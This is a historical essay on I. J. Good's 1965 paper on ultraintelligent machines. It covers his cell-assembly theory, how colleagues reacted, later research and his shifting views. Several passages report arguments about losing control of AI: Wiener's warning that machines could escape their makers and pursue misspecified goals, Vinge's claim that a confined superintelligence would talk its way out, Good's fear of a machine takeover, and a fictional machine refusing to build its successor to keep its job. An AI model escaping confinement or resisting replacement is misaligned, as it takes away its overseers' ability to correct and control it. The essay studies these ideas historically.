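He does give one calculation as a sample of what a quantitative theory might look like. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the neurons is active, that each neuron has *m* inhibitory synapses, and that a single active one is enough to silence it. A neuron escapes inhibition if none of the *m* neurons that could silence it is active, which has a probability of (1 − *b*)ᵐ. The active fraction cannot be larger than the fraction that escapes, so

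*b* < (1 − *b*)ᵐ, and therefore *m* < log *b* / log(1 − *b*).

If *b* is 1/15, the limit is about 39. The online transcription has 52, which does not follow from the formula. Good conjectures that each neuron acquires one inhibitory synapse at each cell division as the brain grows, 31 in all, which is within either limit. He calls the example much more speculative than the rest of the theory. It is also hard to reconcile with the thousands of synapses he gives each neuron, unless only about one in a hundred is inhibitory.

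The only published objection that Good answers directly came from the psychologist Floyd Allport in 1955. Hebb's account of how people perceive a triangle has separate assemblies for the corners and the whole. Allport objected that nothing in this account would prevent a person from perceiving both at once, equally vividly. People in fact see either the parts or the whole.

Good replies that the assembly for the triangle contains some, but not all, of the neurons from each corner's assembly, along with some neurons that belong to none of them. So when the triangle's assembly fires, no corner's assembly is completely active. This explains why seeing the whole does not automatically include seeing the parts, but not why a corner's assembly could not fire separately at the same moment. To explain that, Good needs the assumption, which he built into the theory from the start, that an active assembly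 inhibits all the others.

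## 1964 to 1966: how colleagues could have read the paper

In September 1964, before Good's paper came out, Howard Campaigne, a mathematician and codebreaker at the US National Security Agency, credited Good with the idea of a "last invention" in a speech about machine intelligence. Little other evidence of early readers has been found, so the likely reactions of most of Good's colleagues have to be inferred from what they were publishing on the same questions.

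### Campaigne's last invention

At a conference on military electronics, Campaigne went through Minsky's list of the operations a thinking machine must perform. He said that learning in its simplest form was easy to demonstrate, while in its most general form it would solve all of our problems. If learning had no limit, he added, it would be what Good called "the last invention man will ever have to make".

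Campaigne used Good's phrase but wrote of unlimited learning instead of a machine that designs its successors. He also left out the intelligence explosion and Good's condition that the machine be docile.

The May 1963 draft in his bibliography has no publisher, so the work was circulating before publication. Good was then working in Princeton for a division that did research for Campaigne's agency, which is probably how Campaigne got a copy. Nothing shows how much of it he read or how many other people had a copy.

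Campaigne disagreed with the paper about where to begin. He thought it more productive to start with the machine and find out what limits it than to start with human thought. He pointed out that people had tried for centuries to imitate birds, and that flight came from the propeller and the internal combustion engine, neither of which occurs in nature. His bibliography runs to seven pages but includes nothing by Hebb or Rosenblatt.

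Campaigne was more sympathetic to parallel machines. He thought the brain might be something like "a committee of slow components", and said that hardly anyone had explored how to program one. He also reported that some of his friends would not call a machine intelligent unless it excelled all human beings, and asked who would then be the judge. His friends' standard is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

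### The company the paper kept

The editors of *Advances in Computers* were also early readers, and they evidently liked the subject. Franz Alt worked at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, and Morris Rubinoff at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, where engineers had built the early computer ENIAC. According to the publisher's description of volume 6, the editors were convinced that applying computers to "areas akin to human thinking" was one of the most active frontiers of the time. The two areas listed there are information retrieval and "ultraintelligent machines".

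In the description, the editors call this kind of work "machine-aided cognition", a term they say they borrowed. They probably took it from MIT's Project MAC, since it was one of the official meanings of the initials. The term suits Walston's chapter on retrieval better than Good's, because a machine that far surpasses everyone would do more than aid human thinking.

The rest of the volume was more practical. The contents list in dblp includes chapters on digital training devices, number systems and arithmetic, and whether to send people or machines to explore space. The longest, at 68 pages, was Herbert Gelernter's chapter on collecting data from nuclear particle detectors. Gelernter had earlier written a program that proved geometry theorems. Good's chapter was the third longest of the six.

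According to the description of volume 5 of *Advances in Computers*, the editors chose survey articles to give a balanced sample of the computer field and to emphasize subjects of current interest. Thinking machines had been one of those subjects from the start. dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 1* (1960) lists a chapter by Samuel on programs that play games and one by Bar-Hillel on automatic translation. Long chapters were also normal. dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 2* (1961) lists 159 pages by Kenneth Shoulders on making microscopic electronic components with electron beams, and dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 5* (1964) lists 118 pages by Pask on artificial intelligence and self-organization.

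The subject and length of Good's paper were not out of place, but its speculative character was unusual. Judging by the titles of the 24 chapters in volumes 1, 2, 5 and 6, Good's is the only one presented as speculation. A subscriber who expected a survey would have found one in the long section on retrieval, but not in the theory of subassemblies.

No review of volume 6 has been found, though one may well exist. The *Mathematical Gazette* reviewed the first volume two years after it appeared (*Advances in Computers. Vol. 1*, 1962) and the second after three years (Brooker, 1964, *Advances in Computers. Vol. II*). At that pace, a review of volume 6 would not have appeared until 1967 or 1968. It is also unclear how often the paper was cited before 1970. Some people may have met the argument elsewhere, because Good also wrote "Logic of Man and Machine" for *New Scientist* in 1965. According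 to Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, Good used the article to answer the common view that a machine could never be as intelligent as a person.

### Four bids for an artificial intelligence

In February 1964 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed *The artificial intelligentsia* (Fein, 1964), a satire by the computer consultant Louis Fein. In it, a government laboratory invites bids for machines to perform fourteen tasks, so that people will no longer have to do intelligent things. Four companies reply, each representing a school of research, and a fifth evaluates the bids.

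Calculated Risks, Inc. sells statistical decision machines. Its basic model adds the weights of independent features and picks the most likely category, and a model called Bayes has extra weights for features that depend on one another. The two models use essentially the same arithmetic as Good's retrieval series, which starts with single clues and then adds interactions. Dandylines Enterprises sells nets of threshold units like Rosenblatt's, and Search Limited writes heuristic programs. Optimystica, which stands for the theorists of self-organization, proposes to make an intelligence out of confetti, glue and an iron lung.

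Good belonged to the first two schools and expected to need an ordinary computer as well. Fein's evaluator would have approved of this mixture, since he calls the bidders "cultists" and predicts that future artificial intelligences will probably combine the products of the first three companies.

The evaluator is harder on the promises of workers in the field. They had promised champion chess players, translators and infallible reference librarians, and "they have failed to deliver". Search Limited admits that it does not know why its programs succeed or fail. The evaluator recommends money for research, but he recommends against any contract for development or production because the whole field is still in the research phase.

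Fein exaggerated for comic effect, but he was well informed, and he thanked two people at the Stanford Research Institute who worked on nets. A reader who shared his mood would probably have been impatient with Good's forecast of success within the century, but might have been more receptive to the end of the paper, where Good asks for theorems and experiments.

### Could a machine match a person?

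Good recalled in 1962 that when Turing first wrote about thinking machines, most scientists denied they were feasible. By 1964 opinion had split. Burck (1964) found, in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had already done. The most controversial question was whether a machine could ever form concepts and generalize. Some thought it never would, and others thought the problem was almost solved.

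Mortimer Taube, a librarian by training, was the best-known opponent. He had helped develop the method of searching for documents by combinations of index terms, so he knew one of Good's subjects firsthand. In his book *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), Taube argued that computers carry out formal operations on symbols, and that nobody had shown that thinking or translating consists of such operations. Researchers who tried to mechanize them, he said, were assuming what they had to prove. His complaint was fair, but it shows only that the claims of the time lacked support, not that they were false.

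The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed case in a talk at RAND in August 1964, which RAND issued as a paper the following year. In chess, translation and problem solving, he saw early success on simple cases followed by little progress on harder ones. He compared the optimists to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. He also argued that people think in ways a digital computer cannot copy. A chess player, for example, is vaguely aware of the whole board and notices a weak spot without checking the squares one by one.

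This objection is weaker against Good than against the programmers Dreyfus had in mind. Good had proposed a mechanism for much the same vague awareness in his subassemblies, which work below the level of conscious thought. Dreyfus could have answered that Good had not shown that the mechanism works.

In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value. By 1964, no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, but Burck reports that Simon stood by the forecast. In a book published in 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

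| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Minsky, 1964 | A computer can hold a reasonable conversation | 1974, or 1969 with hard work |
| Samuel, 1964 | Businesspeople discuss problems with computers almost as they do with employees | About 1984 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 |
| Minsky, 1964 | Computers are smarter than people in many ways | About 1994 |
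| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not | 2000 |

Minsky added that if researchers loafed, the conversation might never happen. Good's date was the latest of these, though he was forecasting a much more capable machine. His belief that machines could equal people was disputed, but several leaders of the field shared it. Readers of Simon or Minsky would not have found it eccentric.

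### Who designs the next machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion was much rarer in print, although the idea behind it, that a machine might design intelligent machines, was familiar. "Design intelligent machines" is the eleventh of the fourteen tasks in Fein's request for bids, between writing computer programs and memorizing data. But neither the laboratory nor any of the bidders remarks that a machine able to do this task might soon make the other thirteen easy. Good wrote in his paper that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction.

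Samuel came close to Good's argument but drew the opposite conclusion. He told *Fortune* that programs would one day tell a machine how to design and build a more powerful one. But he insisted that somebody would have to show the machine how first, and that people would need to increase their own understanding to do so. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than the machine ends up with, so people would "necessarily be on top".

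If Samuel was right, there could be no explosion, because machines could improve only as fast as human understanding did. His own checkers program gives some reason to doubt this. He said it beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. But if those advantages let it beat him at checkers, they might also let it surpass him at designing machines. Samuel would have had to show why design was different. Good had another answer to the objection, since he expected a trained net to do things that its builders could not explain.

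The closest thing in print to Good's argument appeared a year after his paper, in Minsky's article on artificial intelligence for the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American* (*Information*, 1966). Minsky wrote that programs with a real capacity to improve themselves would set off a rapid evolutionary process. He called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop" (quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*). Minsky had been a consultant on Good's 1962 anthology and could have met the idea there, but he could also have reached it on his own. His article shows that at least one leading researcher would have found Good's conclusion reasonable.

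### Would people stay in control?

In May 1960 Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that learning machines might escape their makers' control. He cited Samuel's checkers program as proof that a machine can surpass the person who programmed it. He worried that a machine might act so fast that people would understand what it was doing too late to stop it, and that it would pursue the goal it had been given, which might not be quite what people wanted. His example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules count only points, the machine may win on points and ruin the country it was meant to defend.

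Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. He added that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's.

Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's second point. The war machine can do harm without a will of its own, because the fault lies in its programmer's instructions, which it carries out exactly. Samuel's argument is stronger against the idea of a machine that rebels, but Wiener's did not depend on such a machine.

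Burck reports a related worry from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, that a program has only the one motive it is given, while people nearly always have several at once. Neisser thought this harmless in technical work but dangerous if computers took over social, military or moral decisions, where the right answer depends on many aims that nobody has written down. In *Science*, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that a computer's neat, decisive answers would tempt people to stop making such judgments themselves.

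Popular magazines covered the subject too. In U.S. News & World Report (1964), an interviewee said that developments not yet public made "many of us" expect much smarter machines within a decade or so. But the usual worry about computers was jobs. In a panel discussion reported in Caltech's *Computers and Humanity* (1965), a vice president of General Electric said unemployment was among the questions people raised most often. AFIPS (1964), a federation of American computing societies, noted in the preface to its spring conference proceedings that 1964 was midway between the first operation of ENIAC's components in 1944 and George Orwell's *1984*. At the conference, Alice Mary Hilton proposed a constitutional guarantee of income for people who had lost their work to machines. The session on artificial intelligence had three technical papers, on a control system that learned, a program for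 geometric analogies and a program that used theorems.

Good therefore shared his concern about control with some respected figures, though most of the field either disagreed or was thinking about other problems. His remedy was more unusual. Wiener wanted people to choose a machine's purposes more carefully, and Samuel wanted them to understand the machine better, whereas Good hoped that the machine itself would tell them how to control it.

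### Nets as a minority taste

Good preferred nets, but most well-placed observers expected more from programs. Burck called programming the more productive approach so far, and Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. *Fortune* also reported an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the magazine's own figures of ten billion cells with as many as 10,000 connections each give a total of about $1 trillion.

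Rosenblatt and others were still building nets, and the mathematics of nets was improving. Fein's Dandylines presents a recent theorem that a single threshold unit can learn to sort about twice as many patterns as it has adjustable weights. For example, if patterns are sorted into two classes at random and the unit has 1,000 weights, some setting of the weights will almost certainly reproduce the sorting when there are well under 2,000 patterns, and almost certainly none will when there are well over 2,000. Fein notes that the theorem does not cover patterns made only of ons and offs, though twice the number of weights is an upper limit for those as well.

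Good had asked for a theorem of this kind about assemblies in the cortex, but the theorem in Fein's satire covered a much simpler device, with no loops and only one unit to train. A specialist in nets could reasonably have read Good's long section on assemblies as a conjecture that went far beyond what the available mathematics could support, and an admirer of Minsky's criticisms would have been less patient with it.

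### The box in the pen

Most researchers, at least those who had worked on translation, agreed that machines would have to deal with meaning. Bar-Hillel made the most famous argument for this in his chapter in the first volume of *Advances in Computers*. In his example, a child looks for a toy box and finally finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a fountain pen. No dictionary or grammar contains this fact. Bar-Hillel argued that a translating machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of such facts and the ability to infer more. He thought it absurd to expect this, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible.

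An editorial in *Standards for Information Processing*, the July 1963 issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation, was more hopeful. It praised an IBM project on translation from Chinese, in which typists who knew no Chinese identified each character by its shape and a computer produced fairly good English that an editor could tidy up. The magazine expected computers to go on to handle ideas independently of the words that expressed them. A program would label each meaning of a word with its context, such as bridge for the special senses of "trick" and "suit", and then choose the most probable meaning for each sentence. The editorial added that teaching a program to summarize should not be too hard, since many people learn to do it in high school.

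Good's position was between these two. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that a machine needs meanings, but he did not think the quantity of knowledge was an obstacle. Like the editorial, he wanted to choose the most probable meaning. In his theory, "child", "toy" and "box" would all be associated with playpens, and together these associations might well be enough for a machine to choose the right meaning of "pen" without knowing anything about sizes.

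If the child's story ends instead with "The pen was in the box," the clues are the same, but the pen is more likely to be the kind used for writing. Good's series adds up clues without regard to their order, so it gives the same answer for both endings. His assemblies do keep some record of order, as in the recitation of pi, but he did not apply this to sentences. Bar-Hillel could reasonably have said that the hard part of the problem remained.

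Good wanted meanings because they take fewer resources to store and connect than wordings do. Bar-Hillel needed meanings to get a translation right, and R. M. Worthy, a programmer whose computer wrote grammatical but empty verse, told *Fortune* that a machine needs some kind of experience to write a significant sentence. None of these other writers used Good's argument, and it may have been the most original part of the paper for a reader who worked on language.

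### Partners first

Good's least controversial claim was that he expected people and computers to work closely together before any ultraintelligent machine existed. The best-known version of this idea was in Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which compares the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. A computer could do this clerical work while he watched and decided what to try next. The computer would need better memory, programming languages and input and output equipment, and many users would have to share it, because one person thinks too slowly to keep an expensive machine busy.

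People who disagreed about almost everything else could accept that machines should work with people. Taube thought that the two should complement each other. Campaigne quoted him with approval, but still wanted somebody to build a thinking machine as "a matter of self-respect". Fein's evaluator complained that only one of the fourteen tasks, the mathematical assistant, was meant to help a person rather than replace one.

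Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own, and he mentioned an Air Force estimate that machines might be doing militarily significant thinking by themselves by 1980. That would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he allowed that it could be ten or five hundred. His paper was about how to make good use of those years, which he expected to be the most creative in human history, while Good's was about the machine that would end them.

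## 1966 to 2026: what later researchers took from the paper

Good ended his paper by asking for theorems and experiments on cell assemblies. Others produced some of both over the next fifty years, but there is little sign that they were responding to him. Writers who did draw on the paper mostly used a single paragraph of it.

### Assemblies after Good

The theorem Good wanted most would have shown that a very large number of assemblies can exist in one cortex without setting one another off. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins analyzed a simple kind of memory that helps to put this problem in numbers. In the version that fits Good's case, every neuron has a synapse on every other, and each synapse is a switch that starts off. Storing a word turns on all the switches between the neurons in that word's assembly, and they stay on. If an assembly takes up a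 fraction *f* of the neurons, then after *M* words a given switch is still off with probability

(1 − *f*²)ᴹ

With Good's 30,000 words, each represented by an assembly occupying a thirtieth of the cortex, the fraction of switches still off is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Practically every switch is on, so any word would activate all the others. If each assembly occupied only a ten-thousandth of the cortex, 99.97% of the switches would still be off and the words would stay distinct.

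Good's synapses had several strengths and could weaken again, which makes large assemblies more workable. The physicist John Hopfield reported in 1982 that a net with graded synapses could store about 0.15 memories per neuron, even though half of its neurons were active in each memory. At that rate, 200,000 neurons would be enough for 30,000 words. But Hopfield connected every neuron to every other, whereas each neuron in a cortex of five billion would have only thousands of synapses.

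Brain researchers developed Hebb's theory in a different direction from Good. Charles Legéndy in 1967 and Günther Palm in the early 1980s worked on "ignition", in which enough active members of an assembly set off all the rest. In the late 1970s, Valentino Braitenberg began looking for evidence that the anatomy of the cortex is suited to forming assemblies. No brain researcher, these three included, is known to have built on Good's subassembly theory.

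*A Review of Cell Assemblies*, a long survey by Huyck and Passmore from the early 2010s, cites Hebb, Milner, the IBM simulation, Braitenberg and Palm, but not Good. By itself this is weak evidence that the field had forgotten Good, because Huyck and Passmore cite only a fraction of what they read and leave out Legéndy too. They conclude that cell assemblies are "all but certain" to exist, though not that every concept has one. They put the size of an assembly at between a thousand and ten million neurons, out of a hundred billion in the brain. Even the largest of these is less than a tenth the size of Good's assembly for a single word.

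They also imagine large assemblies made of smaller ones at many levels. This resembles Good's idea, but he defined subassemblies as parts that stay active after the whole assembly has stopped, and in the standard model that Huyck and Passmore describe, the whole assembly stays active for seconds. Some of the best evidence for lasting activity comes from rhesus monkeys. Cells in the front of the cortex kept firing faster than usual for up to a minute while a monkey remembered where a reward was. That is within the range Good gave for subassemblies. But the experiment could not show whether those cells were the remains of a larger group that had stopped firing, because an electrode records very few cells. Even at the time of the review, nobody could record more than about a thousand at once. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo and two colleagues proposed that temporarily stronger synapses can hold a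 short-term memory without continuous firing. This is closer to Milner's priming than to Good's alternative.

### Rare words and shuffled chess

Library researchers soon had to deal with the dependence of index terms on one another, the problem Good's retrieval series was meant to solve. In 1977 the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed keeping only the strongest dependences that link all the terms in a tree, without loops. A vocabulary of 1,000 terms then needs 999 corrections for pairs instead of 499,500. This serves a similar purpose to dropping the later terms of Good's series, but it came from other work on approximating probabilities, and there is no evidence that it drew on the 1965 paper.

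Statisticians made more use of Good's mathematics. His 1963 article on maximum entropy and interactions became part of the literature on contingency tables, which count cases classified in several ways. Banks lists these tables among the subjects in which Good innovated. Statisticians could use the article without reading the 1965 paper.

Slava Katz, at IBM, also made important use of Good's work, but he used the 1953 article rather than the 1965 paper. In 1987 he applied the article's method for estimating the probability of events that have never occurred to help a computer recognize speech. The method shows how much probability to reserve for words that have never followed a given word, but not how to divide it among them. Katz divided it according to how common each word is in general. If the program has never seen either "problem" or "pawnbroker" after "chess", and "problem" is a hundred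 times as common elsewhere, "problem" gets a hundred times as large a share.

In the 1965 paper, Good suggested that chess programs should play "randomized chess", in which White's back-row pieces start in a random order, with the bishops on opposite colors, and Black's mirror them. This allows 2,880 starting positions (16 ways to place the bishops times 180 ways to arrange the other six pieces), or 1,440 if left-right mirror images count as the same. Good wanted to stop a machine from winning "merely by means of a stored opening trap". In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer announced a version with 960 starting positions, also to make memorized openings useless. People had shuffled the back row long before either of them, so there is no reason to suppose that Fischer had read Good.

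### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what Rosenblatt's simplest machines can and cannot compute. They asked how many points of the picture each A-unit has to take input from. Some problems need very few points per unit, but others need units that take input from the whole picture, however many units the machine has.

Minsky and Papert's clearest example extends the problem with two lights to a grid of *n* points. The machine must fire when the number of lit points is odd. They proved that at least one A-unit must be connected to all *n* points.

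The answer depends only on how many points are lit, not on which ones. So if a set of weights works, it still works after any rearrangement of the points, and so does the average over all rearrangements. With the averaged weights, the sum depends only on the number of lit points, *m*. Units that depend on single points contribute a multiple of *m*, units that depend on pairs contribute a multiple of *m*(*m* − 1)/2, and so on. If no unit depends on more than *k* points, the sum is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. But the sum has to be below the threshold when no points are lit, above it for one, below it for two, and so on up to all *n* points, so it crosses the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

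For the Mark I, which had 400 photocells, this would require an A-unit connected to all 400. Minsky and Papert also proved that, for any fixed limit on the number of points per unit, some grids are too large for a perceptron to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

The theorem still allows a small machine to solve the odd-or-even problem. Take *n* units that each look at every point, where the first fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are, and so on. Give them weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 in turn. With three points lit, the first three units fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four it is 0. So 400 units would be enough for the Mark I, but somebody has to design them or the machine has to learn them, and Rosenblatt's correction rule did not train that layer. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to nets with more layers would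 be sterile, but they did not prove it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized back-propagation, which made nets with several layers practical to train by working backward from the error in the output to find how much each earlier weight contributed.

The book did not refute Good. A unit that takes input from *k* points at once corresponds to an interaction among *k* clues in his series, and he expected a brain to handle interactions among about six. The theorem would be a serious limit if the series were the whole theory, but Good's net also contains loops, and one assembly leads to the next. Such a net could process the points one at a time, switching between an assembly for "odd" and one for "even", so no unit would need input from the whole grid.

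The 1969 book probably still hurt the paper's reputation. Funders had started to favor programs several years earlier, and after the book fewer computer scientists had a reason to read a long theory of nets. However, no document has been found in which a reader gives this as a reason to ignore Good. The unpopularity of nets was probably not the only thing keeping people from the subassembly theory, since there is no sign that any of them came back to it when nets revived in the 1980s.

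Arthur C. Clarke still linked Good with neural networks in his 1968 novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow such networks automatically. Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film of the same name. In 1969 Minsky published the best-known argument against the simplest kind of neural network.

### Good changes his mind

Good kept the idea of an intelligence explosion for the rest of his life but changed his view of what it would mean for people. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, and gave the early 1990s as the date. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which were still to come. He gave more attention than before to the dangers, and proposed founding an association to deal with them. He also mentioned a scheme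 for "press-button peace" through computerized cooperation between countries, which recalls the United Nations oracle of 1962.

Historians of computing noticed the article for a different reason. Good's list of early machines included a classified British codebreaking computer of 1943, so he had let slip something about his wartime work before he spoke about it more openly in 1976. The article's discussion of machine intelligence seems to have gone uncited until 2012.

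Good was more hopeful in "Ethical Machines", published in 1982. He thought an ultraintelligent machine should be able to read what people have written about ethics, infer one or more consistent ethical systems and work out their consequences. He called this "one reason for not fearing" such a machine. It is not a strong reason, because a machine could understand an ethical system perfectly and still not act on it, as a historian can explain a religion without believing in it.

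The 1965 paper's first sentence says that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The remark comes from an unpublished autobiographical statement, written in the third person, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013). Good also thought that international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover, and he compared people to lemmings.

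This note is private and contains no new argument about machines, so it should not count as a worked-out retraction. Good withdrew his confidence that the machine would save people, but he did not withdraw his prediction that somebody would build it. The reason he gave was also an old concern of his. In 1962 he had already worried about rival American and Russian machines, but had supposed that the machines would agree to merge.

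### One paragraph out of 58 pages

For most of Good's career, the paper was a minor part of his reputation. In the introduction to his 1996 interview, Banks credited Good with about 800 papers and described him as chiefly famous among statisticians for pioneering Bayesian methods. People who wrote about the future of technology brought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a much larger audience.

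Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was probably the most influential of the later researchers who drew on Good's paper. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "singularity" for the point at which machines or people with greater-than-human intelligence make the future impossible to foresee. He quoted Good's definition and the explosion passage, followed by the forecast for the twentieth century. The definition and explosion passage are from page 33, and the forecast is from the conclusions, which start on page 78, so the ellipsis between them omits Good's whole theory of memory and meaning.

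Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". The criticism is fair, though Good briefly mentioned some of these consequences. He wrote that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. He did not discuss what would happen if the first machine were not docile.

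Vinge did not expect people to be able to confine an ultraintelligent machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. He had little doubt that the prisoners, given years of their own time, would talk their way out. He also doubted that builders could rely on rules built into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favor the more dangerous machine. The first argument assumes that the machine would want to get out. The second is closer to the reason Good gave in 1998.

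Later summaries shortened the paper further and sometimes altered it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that Good proposed machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. In Good's famous passage, the machine designs other, better machines. He raises self-improvement in the next paragraph, where he discusses a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor in order to keep its job. He replies that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The difference matters for control because Good's condition, that the machine be docile, applies only to the first machine. If its successors are separate machines, someone has to make sure that they are docile too.

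An excerpt from Barrat's book, published on Gizmodo, calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof", but it is not a proof because it leaves open the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Chalmers did the most to repair this gap by stating the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can always produce one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the series keeps growing. Chalmers thought the premise plausible but listed diminishing returns among the ways it could fail. He treated the passage as an argument to be tested, and his analysis did not depend on cell assemblies.

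Even Virginia Tech, where Good spent the last part of his career, seems to have reissued only three pages of the paper. Its catalogue describes Good's technical report of March 2005 as a three-page reprint from *Advances in Computers*. If these are the first three pages of the original, they end on page 33, just after the explosion passage begins. But the catalogue's abstract reproduces the opening of the introduction, and it discusses the subassembly theory without mentioning an explosion. So there is no reason to think that anyone at Virginia Tech chose the pages to leave that theory out.

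People concerned with the risks of AI began to read more of Good's work around 2012, but not more of this paper. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about those risks quotes the IBM lecture on the aim machines should have and refers readers to the texts of 1962, 1965 and 1970. This restored the history of Good's thinking about control, but not of his thinking about memory. No study from 2025 or 2026 has been found that follows the argument of the whole paper.

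### The forecast

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had only thought it more likely than not that one would be built by then, so the forecast was not necessarily unreasonable, but his more specific dates of 1978 and the early 1990s were also too early. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were large neural networks, as he had expected, and they were doing part of the work of designing their successors. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. These were largely software tasks, and their length was measured by how long a skilled person would need. On a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models had reached up to 27 hours. OpenAI reported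 the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By OpenAI's figures, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, so they were well short of Good's definition of a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
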